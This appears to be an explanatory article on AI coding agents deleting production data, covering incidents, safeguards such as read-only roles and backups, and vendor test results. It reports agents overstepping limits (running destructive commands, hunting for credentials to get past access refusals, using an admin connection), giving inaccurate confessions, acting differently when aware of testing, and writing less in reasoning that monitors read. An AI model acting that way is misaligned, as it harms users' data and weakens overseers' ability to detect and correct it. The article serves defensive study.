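The press widely quoted statements from both agents as confessions. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked the volume's identifier or Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". PC Gamer concludes that the agent knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead.

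The reply is weak evidence for either reading. A model writes such an answer from the latest question and the text of the session, which by then includes a deleted database and an angry user. Another model that took no part in the deletion could read the same text and write much the same confession, so the wording reveals little about what led to the command.

Parts of these statements are also wrong or doubtful. Crane's agent quoted a rule that it said it had broken, but the rule prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that records versions of code. It doesn't mention storage volumes, so the agent applied it too broadly. The Replit agent told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although he had been building the app for nine days. It was also wrong about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged its statements.

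Research on simpler tasks supports the same conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its correct answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school, which was not the method it had used.

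A model's chain of thought can leave out the real cause too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are well over a year old and neither was tested on database work, so the figures don't carry over directly to Opus 4.6.

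An investigator can still use a confession as a list of things to check. The session log would show whether Crane's agent opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it guessed that the volume belonged to staging. To test that, someone could restart the session many times from just before the deletion, label the volume as production in half the runs, and compare how often the agent deletes it. If the label made no difference, a mistake about the environment would be a poor explanation for the deletion.

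### Separate and limited credentials

The simplest protection is to give each environment its own password and keep the production password off the machine where the agent works. The shop's test then could not have reached the customer data. Crane told critics that his company's mistake was "having a production key on our computer", according to PC Gamer.

Separate passwords don't help much if the agent can reach both. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and in one of OpenAI's cases GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for credentials. A team therefore has to look for old keys in settings files, scripts and command histories, as well as in the file the program normally reads. Keeping the production password elsewhere is inconvenient for developers, who must fetch it when they need to investigate a live fault.

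Railway's connector for AI tools is another way to keep keys off the disk. The user logs in through a browser, and the connector issues short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on one of those projects by mistake, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

When an agent needs to see live data, a read-only role (a login that can look at rows but not change them) is the natural choice. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create one for the shop like this:

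```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON accounts, orders, invoices TO agent_reader;
```

With this login, the test would have failed as soon as it tried to import its 100 accounts:

```
ERROR:  permission denied for table accounts
```

This error is more helpful than a wrong row count because it appears before any data is lost and suggests that the test is connected to a database it shouldn't write to. The agent could still misread the error and look for a login with more permissions.

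Partial restrictions protect less than they seem to. If the administrator lets the agent add and change rows but not delete them, one `UPDATE` without a condition could still set every customer's email address to `test@example.com`, which destroys the addresses as thoroughly as a deletion. PostgreSQL can make transactions read-only by default, but any session can switch that setting off, so it guards against accidental writes but not against an agent that switches it off to get past the error.

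The main drawback of a read-only role is that the agent can't run migrations. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner or an administrator can drop the table or alter its columns. A team can let the agent write the migration file and have a separate deployment program, with its own password, run the file after review. This takes longer, and data will still be lost if the reviewer doesn't notice that the migration drops a column.

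### A disposable copy for each task

Fixing a test usually requires writing to a database, so read-only access isn't enough for the job itself. The agent can have a database of its own instead. PostgreSQL can make one from an existing test database in a single command:

```sql
CREATE DATABASE shop_task_42 TEMPLATE shop_test;
```

On a copy of the database, the agent can empty tables, reset the schema and run the tests as often as needed, and somebody drops the copy afterwards. The agent can also commit a deletion and then see the test pass, which it can't do when it rehearses the deletion inside a transaction.

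The command above works only while no one else is connected to the original database, so it isn't practical for a busy live one. Some hosting companies offer copies that share unchanged data with the original and so take up little extra space. A copy of production also contains customers' personal details, which the team may have to remove or disguise first.

The copy's contents determine which mistakes it reveals. If the team builds it from fixtures and `orders` is empty, `TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE` will look harmless. If it has realistic data, counting rows before and after the change would show `orders` going from 48,000 rows to 0. Someone has to compare the counts, because the test doesn't check them.

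A copy must also be self-contained. In the Windows junctions case, the developer had given the agent a copy, but links inside it led to the live files. A copied application can have the same problem if its settings still contain the production connection string.

### Human approval, and how it wears out

Eventually somebody has to run the change on production, and a person can approve it first. What the person sees matters a great deal. Consider two ways of asking about the same command in the shop:

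```
Run "TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE"?  [y/n]
```

```
Database:  shop (PRODUCTION)
Delete     12,100 rows from accounts
Delete     48,000 rows from orders
Delete     31,000 rows from invoices
```

The first question is a request to approve a command whose effects depend on foreign keys and a connection string that isn't shown. The second lists those effects. A developer who believed that `accounts` held old fixtures would probably still stop on seeing the 48,000 orders. But an itemised list can't correct every mistake. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev approved the destruction of his own servers because he shared the agent's false belief about what was on the list.

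The software also has to hold the change until the user answers. Lemkin's agent had a rule to show every proposed change before making it, according to Analytics India Magazine, but it ran the deletion without doing so. Railway's website, by contrast, collects changes to a project for review and applies none of them until the user deploys them. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent can type a name, so only the text message would meet his standard.

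People who see too many permission requests stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose a developer answers 50 requests a day for 220 working days, and one of those 11,000 requests would destroy production data. Approving without reading would be right 10,999 times, so the developer learns to stop reading. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Prompts therefore rarely stop an action, though this doesn't prove that users approve carelessly, since most requests may deserve a yes.

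Stronger evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked past about 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms. In both browsers, users clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People can evidently take warnings seriously, but they are much less likely to when the warnings are usually wrong.

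It helps if the agent rarely has to ask for permission. An agent working in a disposable copy needs no permission for anything it does there, so the developer can give full attention to the one change that will reach production. Users who tire of constant prompts may turn them all off, as many of those who lost their home directories to GPT-5.6 had done. Some products have a second model review each command automatically, which demands less of the user's attention but can fail if both models misread the same evidence.

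### Delayed deletion

With deletion protection on, a hosting company's system won't delete a database or volume until somebody turns the protection off. With soft deletion, the system accepts the request but keeps the data for a time. Railway already kept data for 48 hours when it was deleted through the website. After the PocketOS case, the company extended the delay to its programming interface and to backups, so Crane would now have two days to undo the same request.

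Both methods protect against the deletion of a whole database, but not of the rows inside it. They would have saved PocketOS but would do nothing for the shop, which lost only rows. An agent with administrator rights may also switch off the protection, especially if the error message explains how. A fixed delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers depended on the system. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would be over before Monday.

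An undo feature may also fail when someone first needs it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes accidentally deleting a volume during a clean-up, then attaching it to a service again before the deletion delay ended. Railway's tool listed the volume as ready, but it still had a deletion date and the customer couldn't open the files. The volume held only development data, so the failure did little harm.

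Railway also promoted a product called Guardrails after the PocketOS case. Abdelwahab's post describes it as a way for administrators to disable certain actions for other team members. The two policies available at the time restricted public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have prevented a deletion.

### Backups kept apart and tested

Of these protections, only backups still help after all the others have failed, provided the backups weren't destroyed too. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a hosted database together with its snapshots, the host's saved copies. At least one backup should therefore be kept in a different account or with a different company, so that the login that can delete the database can't change or delete that backup.

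A backup on the same volume would have been enough in the shop's case. `TRUNCATE` empties tables but doesn't delete backup files, so the shop could have restored the previous day's copy. Crane therefore goes too far when he writes that a copy on the same volume protects against nothing that matters. The shop still needs another copy elsewhere in case someone deletes the volume or the disk breaks.

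The time between backups limits how much recent work is lost. Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly schedules. With a daily backup, the shop would lose at most one day's orders and about eleven new accounts. Databases can also keep a continuous record of changes, which lets an administrator restore the data to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the `TRUNCATE`. This takes more storage and is harder to set up.

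How long the backups last matters if nobody notices the loss right away. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, so if the shop discovered on the tenth day that an agent had emptied a table, every remaining daily backup would date from after the deletion. The shop would need a weekly backup, which Railway keeps for 27 days but makes only if somebody has selected that schedule too.

Restoring a backup can cause a second loss, because new customers may have registered since the deletion and replacing the live database with yesterday's copy would remove them. It is safer to restore the copy as a separate database and transfer only the missing rows. When Railway restores a backup, it creates a new volume, keeps the old one and waits for the user to approve the switch, so the newer records survive on the old volume. But Railway can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came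 from, which makes it awkward to practise restores without involving the production service.

Practice is still the only way to find out whether a backup works. A restoration can finish without an error and produce tables with no rows, if the backup ran after an agent had reset the database. After a trial restoration, the shop could run one query on the result:

```sql
SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM accounts;
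```

It should return about 12,000 accounts, the newest of them created shortly before the backup was made.

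## How often models destroy data, and what training has changed

How much effort a team should put into these protections depends partly on how often agents destroy data. We can't calculate that rate from public incidents, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Three developers lost files or a database to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That would be a rate of 0.03 per cent if people had run the model 10,000 times by then, but 0.00003 per cent if they had run it 10 million times.

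Losses that attract attention are also more likely to become public. A wiped production database makes a good story, especially if a new flagship model did it, while a developer who loses an afternoon's test data has little reason to post about it. Other losses are probably never reported. A company may prefer not to tell its customers, and after a deletion like the shop's, which leaves a passing test, the team may not connect the missing rows with the agent. The true number could therefore be well above or well below what the reports suggest.

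Several reports can also be based on one person's account. Every published report of the Supabase loss, for instance, relies on one developer's Reddit post. First accounts can also be wrong about the damage, as Crane's was when he thought three months of bookings were gone.

Incident reports are just as weak as evidence for comparing one setting with another. Vaughan points out that every reported GPT-5.6 Sol deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox, and takes this as proof that the sandbox was never optional. There is good reason to think a sandbox helps, since it blocks commands that reach outside the project. But the reports add little evidence for this, because nobody has published the share of users who had full access. If 80 per cent of sessions ran that way, three losses out of three would fall in full-access mode about half the time even if the sandbox did nothing. OpenAI's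 statement was also weaker than Vaughan's, since Sottiaux said only that full access without a sandbox was the most common set-up among those affected.

Measuring how often agents destroy data requires running them many times and counting the failures. OpenAI has published such counts for its coding models since late 2025.

### OpenAI's overwrite test

The test first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model. OpenAI was concerned that harmless-sounding requests can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. For example, an agent asked to "clean the folder" can run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If asked to "reset the branch", it can run `git reset --hard`, which discards changes not yet saved to the project's history.

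OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. This could happen when an agent finds that a file has changed since it last worked on it, mistakes the change for a fault, and restores the earlier version, erasing the user's edit.

During reinforcement learning, a second model recreated that situation by playing the user and making conflicting edits while the agent worked on a task. The agent received a reward if it got through the task without reverting those edits. This discourages the agent from destroying somebody else's work, which a reward for passing tests alone does not do.

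The test measures the same skill, and OpenAI scores the result from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The score is presumably the share of trials in which the model left the user's changes alone.

| Model | Score | Card | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 | Training with a simulated user |
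| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 | Same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 | Same training, plus extra instructions about conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 | Training to undo only its own work |
| GPT-5.5 (later version) | 0.88 | July 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 | Trained to do without the extra instructions |
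| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 | As for Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 | As for Sol |

The scores from 2025 are too old to show what a current agent will do. They are mainly useful for judging the training, but the evidence that it worked is weaker than the steady rise suggests. OpenAI compared successive models, which differ in many ways, rather than the same model trained with and without the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored nine points higher than GPT-5-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained four of those points, and the card describes the new training only for Max. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) shows that the next model, which had the same training, gained one point.

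The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training as before, but says that Codex's command-line program now also instructed the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI tested its earlier models with extra prompting of this kind. It tested GPT-5.6 without it, and the score fell by five points. The models also changed between tests, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the prompt, but some of the caution in the earlier scores probably came from it.

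OpenAI describes Sol's 0.83 as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, but if the scores are shares of trials, Sol overwrote something about 40 per cent more often, in 17 per cent of trials compared with 12 per cent. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, did so in 27 per cent. Smaller differences are less meaningful, because GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.90 in one card and 0.88 in the next, and OpenAI warns that such comparison values shift between versions of a model.

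A model can also score well on avoidance by achieving nothing. An agent that gives up at once never overwrites a file. In July, OpenAI therefore added a combined score, for finishing a difficult task correctly and leaving the planted data intact. GPT-5.5 and Sol both got 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Taken with the avoidance scores, these figures divide the trials into three groups:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
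|---|---|---|
| Overwrote the user's changes or data | 12% | 17% |
| Left them alone but did not finish the task correctly | 44% | 39% |
| Left them alone and finished correctly | 44% | 44% |

Sol did the whole job as often as GPT-5.5, but when it failed, it was more likely to have destroyed something. The equal combined scores don't show this difference, which matters because a developer would much rather have an unfinished task than a lost file.

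### Telling its own leftovers from the user's work

Agents sometimes have to delete data. A user may ask an agent to undo what it has just done, and the agent then has to delete its own work without deleting anyone else's. The shop's agent faced a similar problem when it mistook 12,000 customers' records for leftovers from earlier test runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this second skill. After a long session, the agent must revert its own changes while protecting work attributed to a simulated user. OpenAI scores perfect reversion and preservation of the user's work separately.

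| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions on tasks that didn't call for deletion, but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on tasks that did. The habit it had learned from the simulated user's conflicting edits evidently didn't extend to clean-ups. GPT-5.5 did much better, scoring 0.57, after OpenAI also trained its agents on this kind of task, but it still failed often. The sessions were chosen to be hard, so this score doesn't estimate how often ordinary clean-ups go wrong.

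Both tests concern files and edits in a workspace, where an agent can use git to see who changed a file and when. A row in `accounts` may have no such record, so an agent that has learned to recognise other people's edits could still be unable to tell which rows belong to someone else.

### Replaying real coding sessions

Most real sessions don't contain the kind of conflict that the overwrite test plants in every task. OpenAI estimates how a model will behave in ordinary use by replaying the staff coding sessions mentioned earlier, with the new model rewriting only the last turn of each. It calls this method deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that standard evaluations often rely on deliberately tricky prompts written by experts, while this method, in theory, tests how the model will act in real use.

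In the GPT-5.6 replays, a simulator model invented the results of commands. OpenAI gave it the exact state of the code at the time, a store of past commands with their results, and the original session. A judge model then tried to tell the real session from the replay in each pair, and wrongly chose the replay 42 per cent of the time. Perfect imitations would be chosen 50 per cent of the time, so the replays were good but distinguishable.

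A monitor grades each new turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling a monitoring system, disguising commands to get past security controls, and uploading private code to an unapproved service, so the count covers much more than lost data. Severity 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor found none by GPT-5.6 Sol.

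In April, OpenAI reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01 per cent for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's July text gives no comparable percentages for the increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Monitoring of real staff sessions with Sol showed an increase of similar size, so the simulator probably did not cause the increase.

GPT-5.5 achieved the best results so far on both the overwrite test and the clean-up test. But when OpenAI sorted the flagged sessions from the realistic April replays by type, sessions where the model treated existing work as its own were among those that had become significantly more common since GPT-5.4 Thinking. Nearly all of the increase was of low severity, but the clean-up training was meant to correct this same confusion. Either the training worked only on sessions resembling its own examples, or GPT-5.5's other changes outweighed it.

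The monitor also has limits. OpenAI tested it repeatedly on 21 real sessions that staff had labelled severity 3, and it caught them 97.6 per cent of the time. It caught 69 per cent of 63 borderline sessions. The researchers also removed a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to imitate a kind nobody had foreseen. It still graded 95 per cent of the severity-3 cases as at least severity 2, but fewer than half as severity 3.

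An honest mistake is hard for such a monitor to detect, because the monitor relies mainly on the model's written reasoning. The shop's agent would have written that it was clearing old fixtures from a test table, as a competent agent would before a harmless deletion. To recognise the danger, the monitor would have to pick up something the agent had missed, such as the production host name in an earlier result. The replay might not even contain that clue, if the simulator invented a result without it. The overwrite test avoids this problem because it scores whether the data survived, regardless of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's two methods complement each other, since the replays are realistic but probably miss honest mistakes, which the overwrite test catches in an artificial setting.

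### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a larger set of tests, most of which compare it directly with Sol. The figures below, from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), measure different things from the overwrite test, so they aren't comparable with its scores. Lower is better in every row.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
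| Destructive actions in workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome in workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Looking for a way round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get round a refusal by the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
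| Flags of severity 3 or higher in replayed coding sessions | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The workplace tasks come closest to testing for accidental harm. The agent uses realistic programs for email, messaging, project management and sales, and nobody is attacking it. The tasks are hard because the instructions are ambiguous, the permissions are complicated, and some of the resources look alike, as a test database and a production database do. Every task can be completed safely. Sol did something destructive in 2.9 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

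The confirmation policy is a default set of instructions for when the model must stop and get the user's approval. With it, all four models in the comparison, including the smaller Terra and Luna, had a destructive-action rate of 0.0 per cent. A rule that requires approval for every deletion of a certain kind has an advantage over "never delete customer data", because the agent only has to know that it is about to delete something, not whether the data matters. The user still has to recognise the mistake when asked to approve the deletion.

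The behaviour may still happen occasionally even when the measured rate is 0.0 per cent. By the rule of thumb given earlier, if OpenAI had run 500 trials and seen no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. The tasks also involve office programs, and the kinds OpenAI lists don't include database migrations.

The test with warnings measures how often agents look for a way around a barrier they should respect. Each run starts just after the agent has met one, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have learned the answers from it. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the normal safeguards were off. The PocketOS agent, which came from another company, behaved much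 like this when it met a credential mismatch and went looking for a token.

OpenAI compared the two models on the same 54,218 tasks in the replayed coding sessions. Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 or higher, and Sol received 73. The gap is hard to explain by chance, because a split this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 comparisons if each of the 107 flags were equally likely to fall on either model.

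These rates can't be compared with the ones from April. Sol's 0.135 per cent is more than thirteen times GPT-5.5's 0.01 per cent, but much of that gap could come from changes in how OpenAI measured. By September it was tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6, and it had selected only tasks in which the agent used at least one tool. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are still sound.

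The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. This matters for databases because an agent that responds to a refusal by finding a more powerful connection bypasses the protection a limited login is supposed to give. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages. In another, a user wanted fake users added to a staging workspace for testing. When the normal route refused access, Astra opened an administrator's connection and wrote the records directly into the database. Nothing in the summary suggests that data was lost.

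Astra's lower rates are harder to interpret because it is better at noticing when it is being tested, and a model may be more careful when it thinks it is being watched. Its reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This check does not rule out an effect from suspicions the model doesn't write down.

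The other difficulty is that OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor in the replays uses. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor having less evidence. Sol, by contrast, described its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 in a separate monitoring test, so a monitor caught more of them. OpenAI warned readers not to take this as proof that Sol deleted more. OpenAI thinks highly destructive commands should be obvious even to a monitor that sees only actions, so the problem is probably smaller for a dropped table than for subtler faults.

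Astra very likely overreaches less than Sol, since tests with several designs all show this. No one knows how much less often it would empty the wrong table.

### Evidence from outside the company

Every figure so far comes from OpenAI's tests of its own products. Two outside groups examined Astra before its release, and OpenAI published summaries of their results. Neither group tested database work, but both results are relevant to how much to trust a low rate.

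The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have been connected to the internet by accident. Targets on the internet were not part of the exercises. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out these attacks more explicitly, Astra made them in 2 of 500 runs.

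This is a cleaner experiment than a comparison between two models, because only the instructions changed. It supports OpenAI's diagnosis that its models read instructions too permissively. It also suggests that a plain written limit is worth having, at least when the model can tell that the limit applies. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of the trajectories the institute examined for this behaviour, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. An agent running unattended overnight would be in the same position. The environment was entirely simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be, so the institute can't yet tell how Astra would behave with real targets.

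Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given those figures and the short time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. This objection applies less to OpenAI's replays, because they start from real work, but it may well apply to the workplace tasks.

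In their July 2026 essay *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan compare agents to genies that grant the words of a wish and not its meaning. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan, for example, might cancel the plan. They argue that developers need to measure this gap between words and meaning, which they call the "Genie coefficient," because dozens of benchmarks score coding and reasoning but none scores whether a system did what the user meant.

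They overstate the gap a little. OpenAI's severity-3 count is already based on whether a reasonable user would object to what the model did. But it depends on OpenAI's private sessions and monitor, so outsiders can't repeat it or run it on a rival's model. A shared measure is still needed, because the problem isn't confined to one company. Schneier and Raghavan note that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has warned of "excessive proactiveness" in its own latest model.

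A Genie coefficient would still miss errors like the one the shop's agent made. The agent understood the request but was wrong about a fact. To test for that kind of error, researchers would have to put valuable data behind a misleading name or connection string, ask an agent for an ordinary repair, and count the rows afterwards. Every run would need two versions of the database, one where the deletion is harmless and one where it isn't, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by never deleting anything.

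### What a low rate means over many sessions

A failure rate of 17 per cent on a test can be consistent with a rate of a few hundredths of a per cent in ordinary sessions, if few of those sessions contain data that the agent could easily destroy by mistake. The chance of a loss in a session is the chance that it contains such data, multiplied by the chance that the agent mishandles it. If one session in 1,000 contains such data and the agent mishandles 17 per cent of those cases, it will destroy something in 0.017 per cent of all sessions.

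Suppose the rate is 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. This is an illustration, and no published figure gives the rate for databases. If p is the rate and a team runs n independent sessions, the chance that at least one of them ends in a loss is

```
P(at least one loss) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The expression in brackets is the chance that a single session passes without a loss, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n sessions do. For 1,000 sessions, 0.9998 to the power 1,000 is about 0.82, so the chance of at least one loss is about 18 per cent. Ten developers who each start five sessions a day would reach 1,000 in 20 working days.

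| Sessions | At least one loss, at 0.02% | At least one loss, at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 12,000 (a year for the ten developers) | 91% | 70% |

The right-hand column gives the risk if the rate were halved, which is roughly the improvement from Sol to Astra in the replayed sessions. Halving the rate nearly halves the risk for a single month. Over a year, the team would still be more likely than not to lose data, so a better model would mostly delay the first loss rather than prevent it. How severe a loss is depends on permissions and backups, which the formula leaves out.

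OpenAI's replays measure the risk in one turn, the model's response to one message, but a session may have many turns, and the risk accumulates. If each turn carried a 0.02 per cent risk of data loss, a ten-turn session would carry about 0.2 per cent, and 1,000 such sessions would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one loss.

The formula also holds only if the outcomes of different sessions are independent. Within a project they usually aren't, because the sessions share the same settings file, misleading table names and passwords. Suppose that 1 project in 50 has a production connection string in its test settings, that an agent working there has a 1 per cent chance per session of destroying data, and that all other projects are safe. The average over all sessions is still 0.02 per cent. A team that runs 1,000 sessions in one project now has a 2 per cent chance of any loss, not 18 per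 cent, because its project is probably safe. But a team in a dangerous project is almost certain to lose data, and would lose it about ten times if it never corrected the settings.

The average rate is useless to such a team, which would learn far more from checking the connection string once than from reading any system card. A clean record is also weak reassurance, because a project with the 1 per cent risk would still get through a hundred sessions without a loss 37 per cent of the time.

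Failures in different projects can also be correlated, because the sessions use the same model. GPT-5.6's tendency to redefine `$HOME` was a single fault that reached every user on the same day. A company with hundreds of separate teams might go months without an incident and then have several in the week after a model update.

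## Whether an honest mistake counts as misalignment

After the database was lost, the shop's developer could call the agent misaligned because it did something nobody wanted. A researcher could reply that the agent was aligned and only got a fact wrong. They might agree on what the session log shows and still disagree about whether a better-informed agent would be safe, which affects what they should fix.

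### An agent that is trying to help

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants. He has used the word this way since 2017. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that misses an action's harmful side effect can still be aligned in his sense. The shop's agent can be too, because it wanted the test to pass and the customers' records to survive, and believed it was achieving both.

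This definition separates problems that need different remedies. A note explaining what `accounts` contains would have prevented the shop's agent from making its mistake, because the agent meant well and lacked a fact, but it would not stop an agent that wanted to do damage. Greater ability should also make honest mistakes rarer but hostile agents more dangerous.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction. It defines an "accident" as any unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. In some, the designer gave the system the wrong objective. In others, the objective was right, and the system misbehaved only because it had learned too little about the world.

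The replay experiment proposed for the PocketOS case would help to tell these apart in the shop. Half the runs would include a note saying that `accounts` holds real customers. The other half should include an equally prominent note about something irrelevant, in case any note makes the agent more careful.

An agent can also know the facts but follow its instructions too literally, like a genie. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the genie as "indifferent to whether the wish was wise". In the shop example, such an agent would have known that the rows were customers and deleted them anyway, because the request mentioned only the test. It would be misaligned under Christiano's definition.

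Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making AI systems produce good outcomes. Under that definition, an agent that destroys data by mistake falls short of alignment, whatever its motives. This part of the dispute ends once each side defines the word. Christiano's definition is hard to apply in practice because, as he acknowledges, it is unclear how words like "trying" apply to an AI system. An investigator has to infer the motive from the model's actions and written reasoning, and the reasoning can be incomplete.

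### What OpenAI's severity scale counts

On OpenAI's scale, misaligned behaviour reaches severity 3 if a reasonable user would strongly object to it. One example is deleting cloud data without approval, with no condition about what the model believed. The shop's developer would certainly have objected, so the deletion seems to qualify.

The wording leaves some doubt, however, because the user's objection determines only how severe the misaligned behaviour is. A reviewer first has to decide whether the behaviour was misaligned. OpenAI bases that judgement on the model's chain of thought. It says that overeagerness and permissive reading can make a model "careless" about actions that destroy things outside the task. Carelessness doesn't require a bad motive, so OpenAI's category is wider than Christiano's. An agent that checked conscientiously and was still deceived would probably fall outside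 both categories.

OpenAI doesn't classify accidental deletion consistently. The GPT-5.6 system card reports the overwrite test in its chapter on model safety, under a heading about "accidental" data destruction, and the severity counts in its chapter on alignment. But the alignment chapter also describes a test based on the overwrite test as a probe of misalignment.

The choice of definition affects how to interpret the published rates. If reviewers leave out honest mistakes, a model could have a low severity-3 rate and still often delete the wrong table. Counting every unwanted deletion, and recording the suspected cause separately, would be useful under either definition.

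### Care as part of the request

People who ask for a passing test also want the agent to be careful, and more careful when there is more to lose. An accountant who shreds a box without opening it has failed the client, even if the accountant believed it held old newspapers. On this view, the shop's agent failed its user before it deleted anything, when it skipped a one-minute query that could have spared the user weeks of work.

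Someone who accepts Christiano's definition could reply that not asking might have been a second honest mistake, about the need to check. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask a question by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be, and the assistant can get that judgment wrong too.

An experiment could help to settle this, because the case for checking depends on both the chance of being wrong and the size of the loss. Researchers could give an agent the same misleading database with one of two notes, "we have hourly backups" or "we have no backups". The evidence about the rows would be the same, but a mistake would do far more damage without backups. An agent that ran the query in 5 per cent of runs with either note would be ignoring something its user cares a lot about. If it ran the query in 80 per cent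 of runs with backups and 5 per cent without, it would be weighing the stakes, and its remaining failures would look more like errors of judgement. The agent that ignored the backups would need different training, and more facts about one database would help it only with that database.

Two recent benchmarks bear on this distinction but do not settle it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents often act without reading the code their change depends on, or after misreading it, and that they do more than the task requires. On file management tasks they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of cases, and on system tasks they disturbed the environment in up to 53 per cent, for instance by installing packages. The agents still appeared to complete their tasks, so checking only the end result would have missed these faults.

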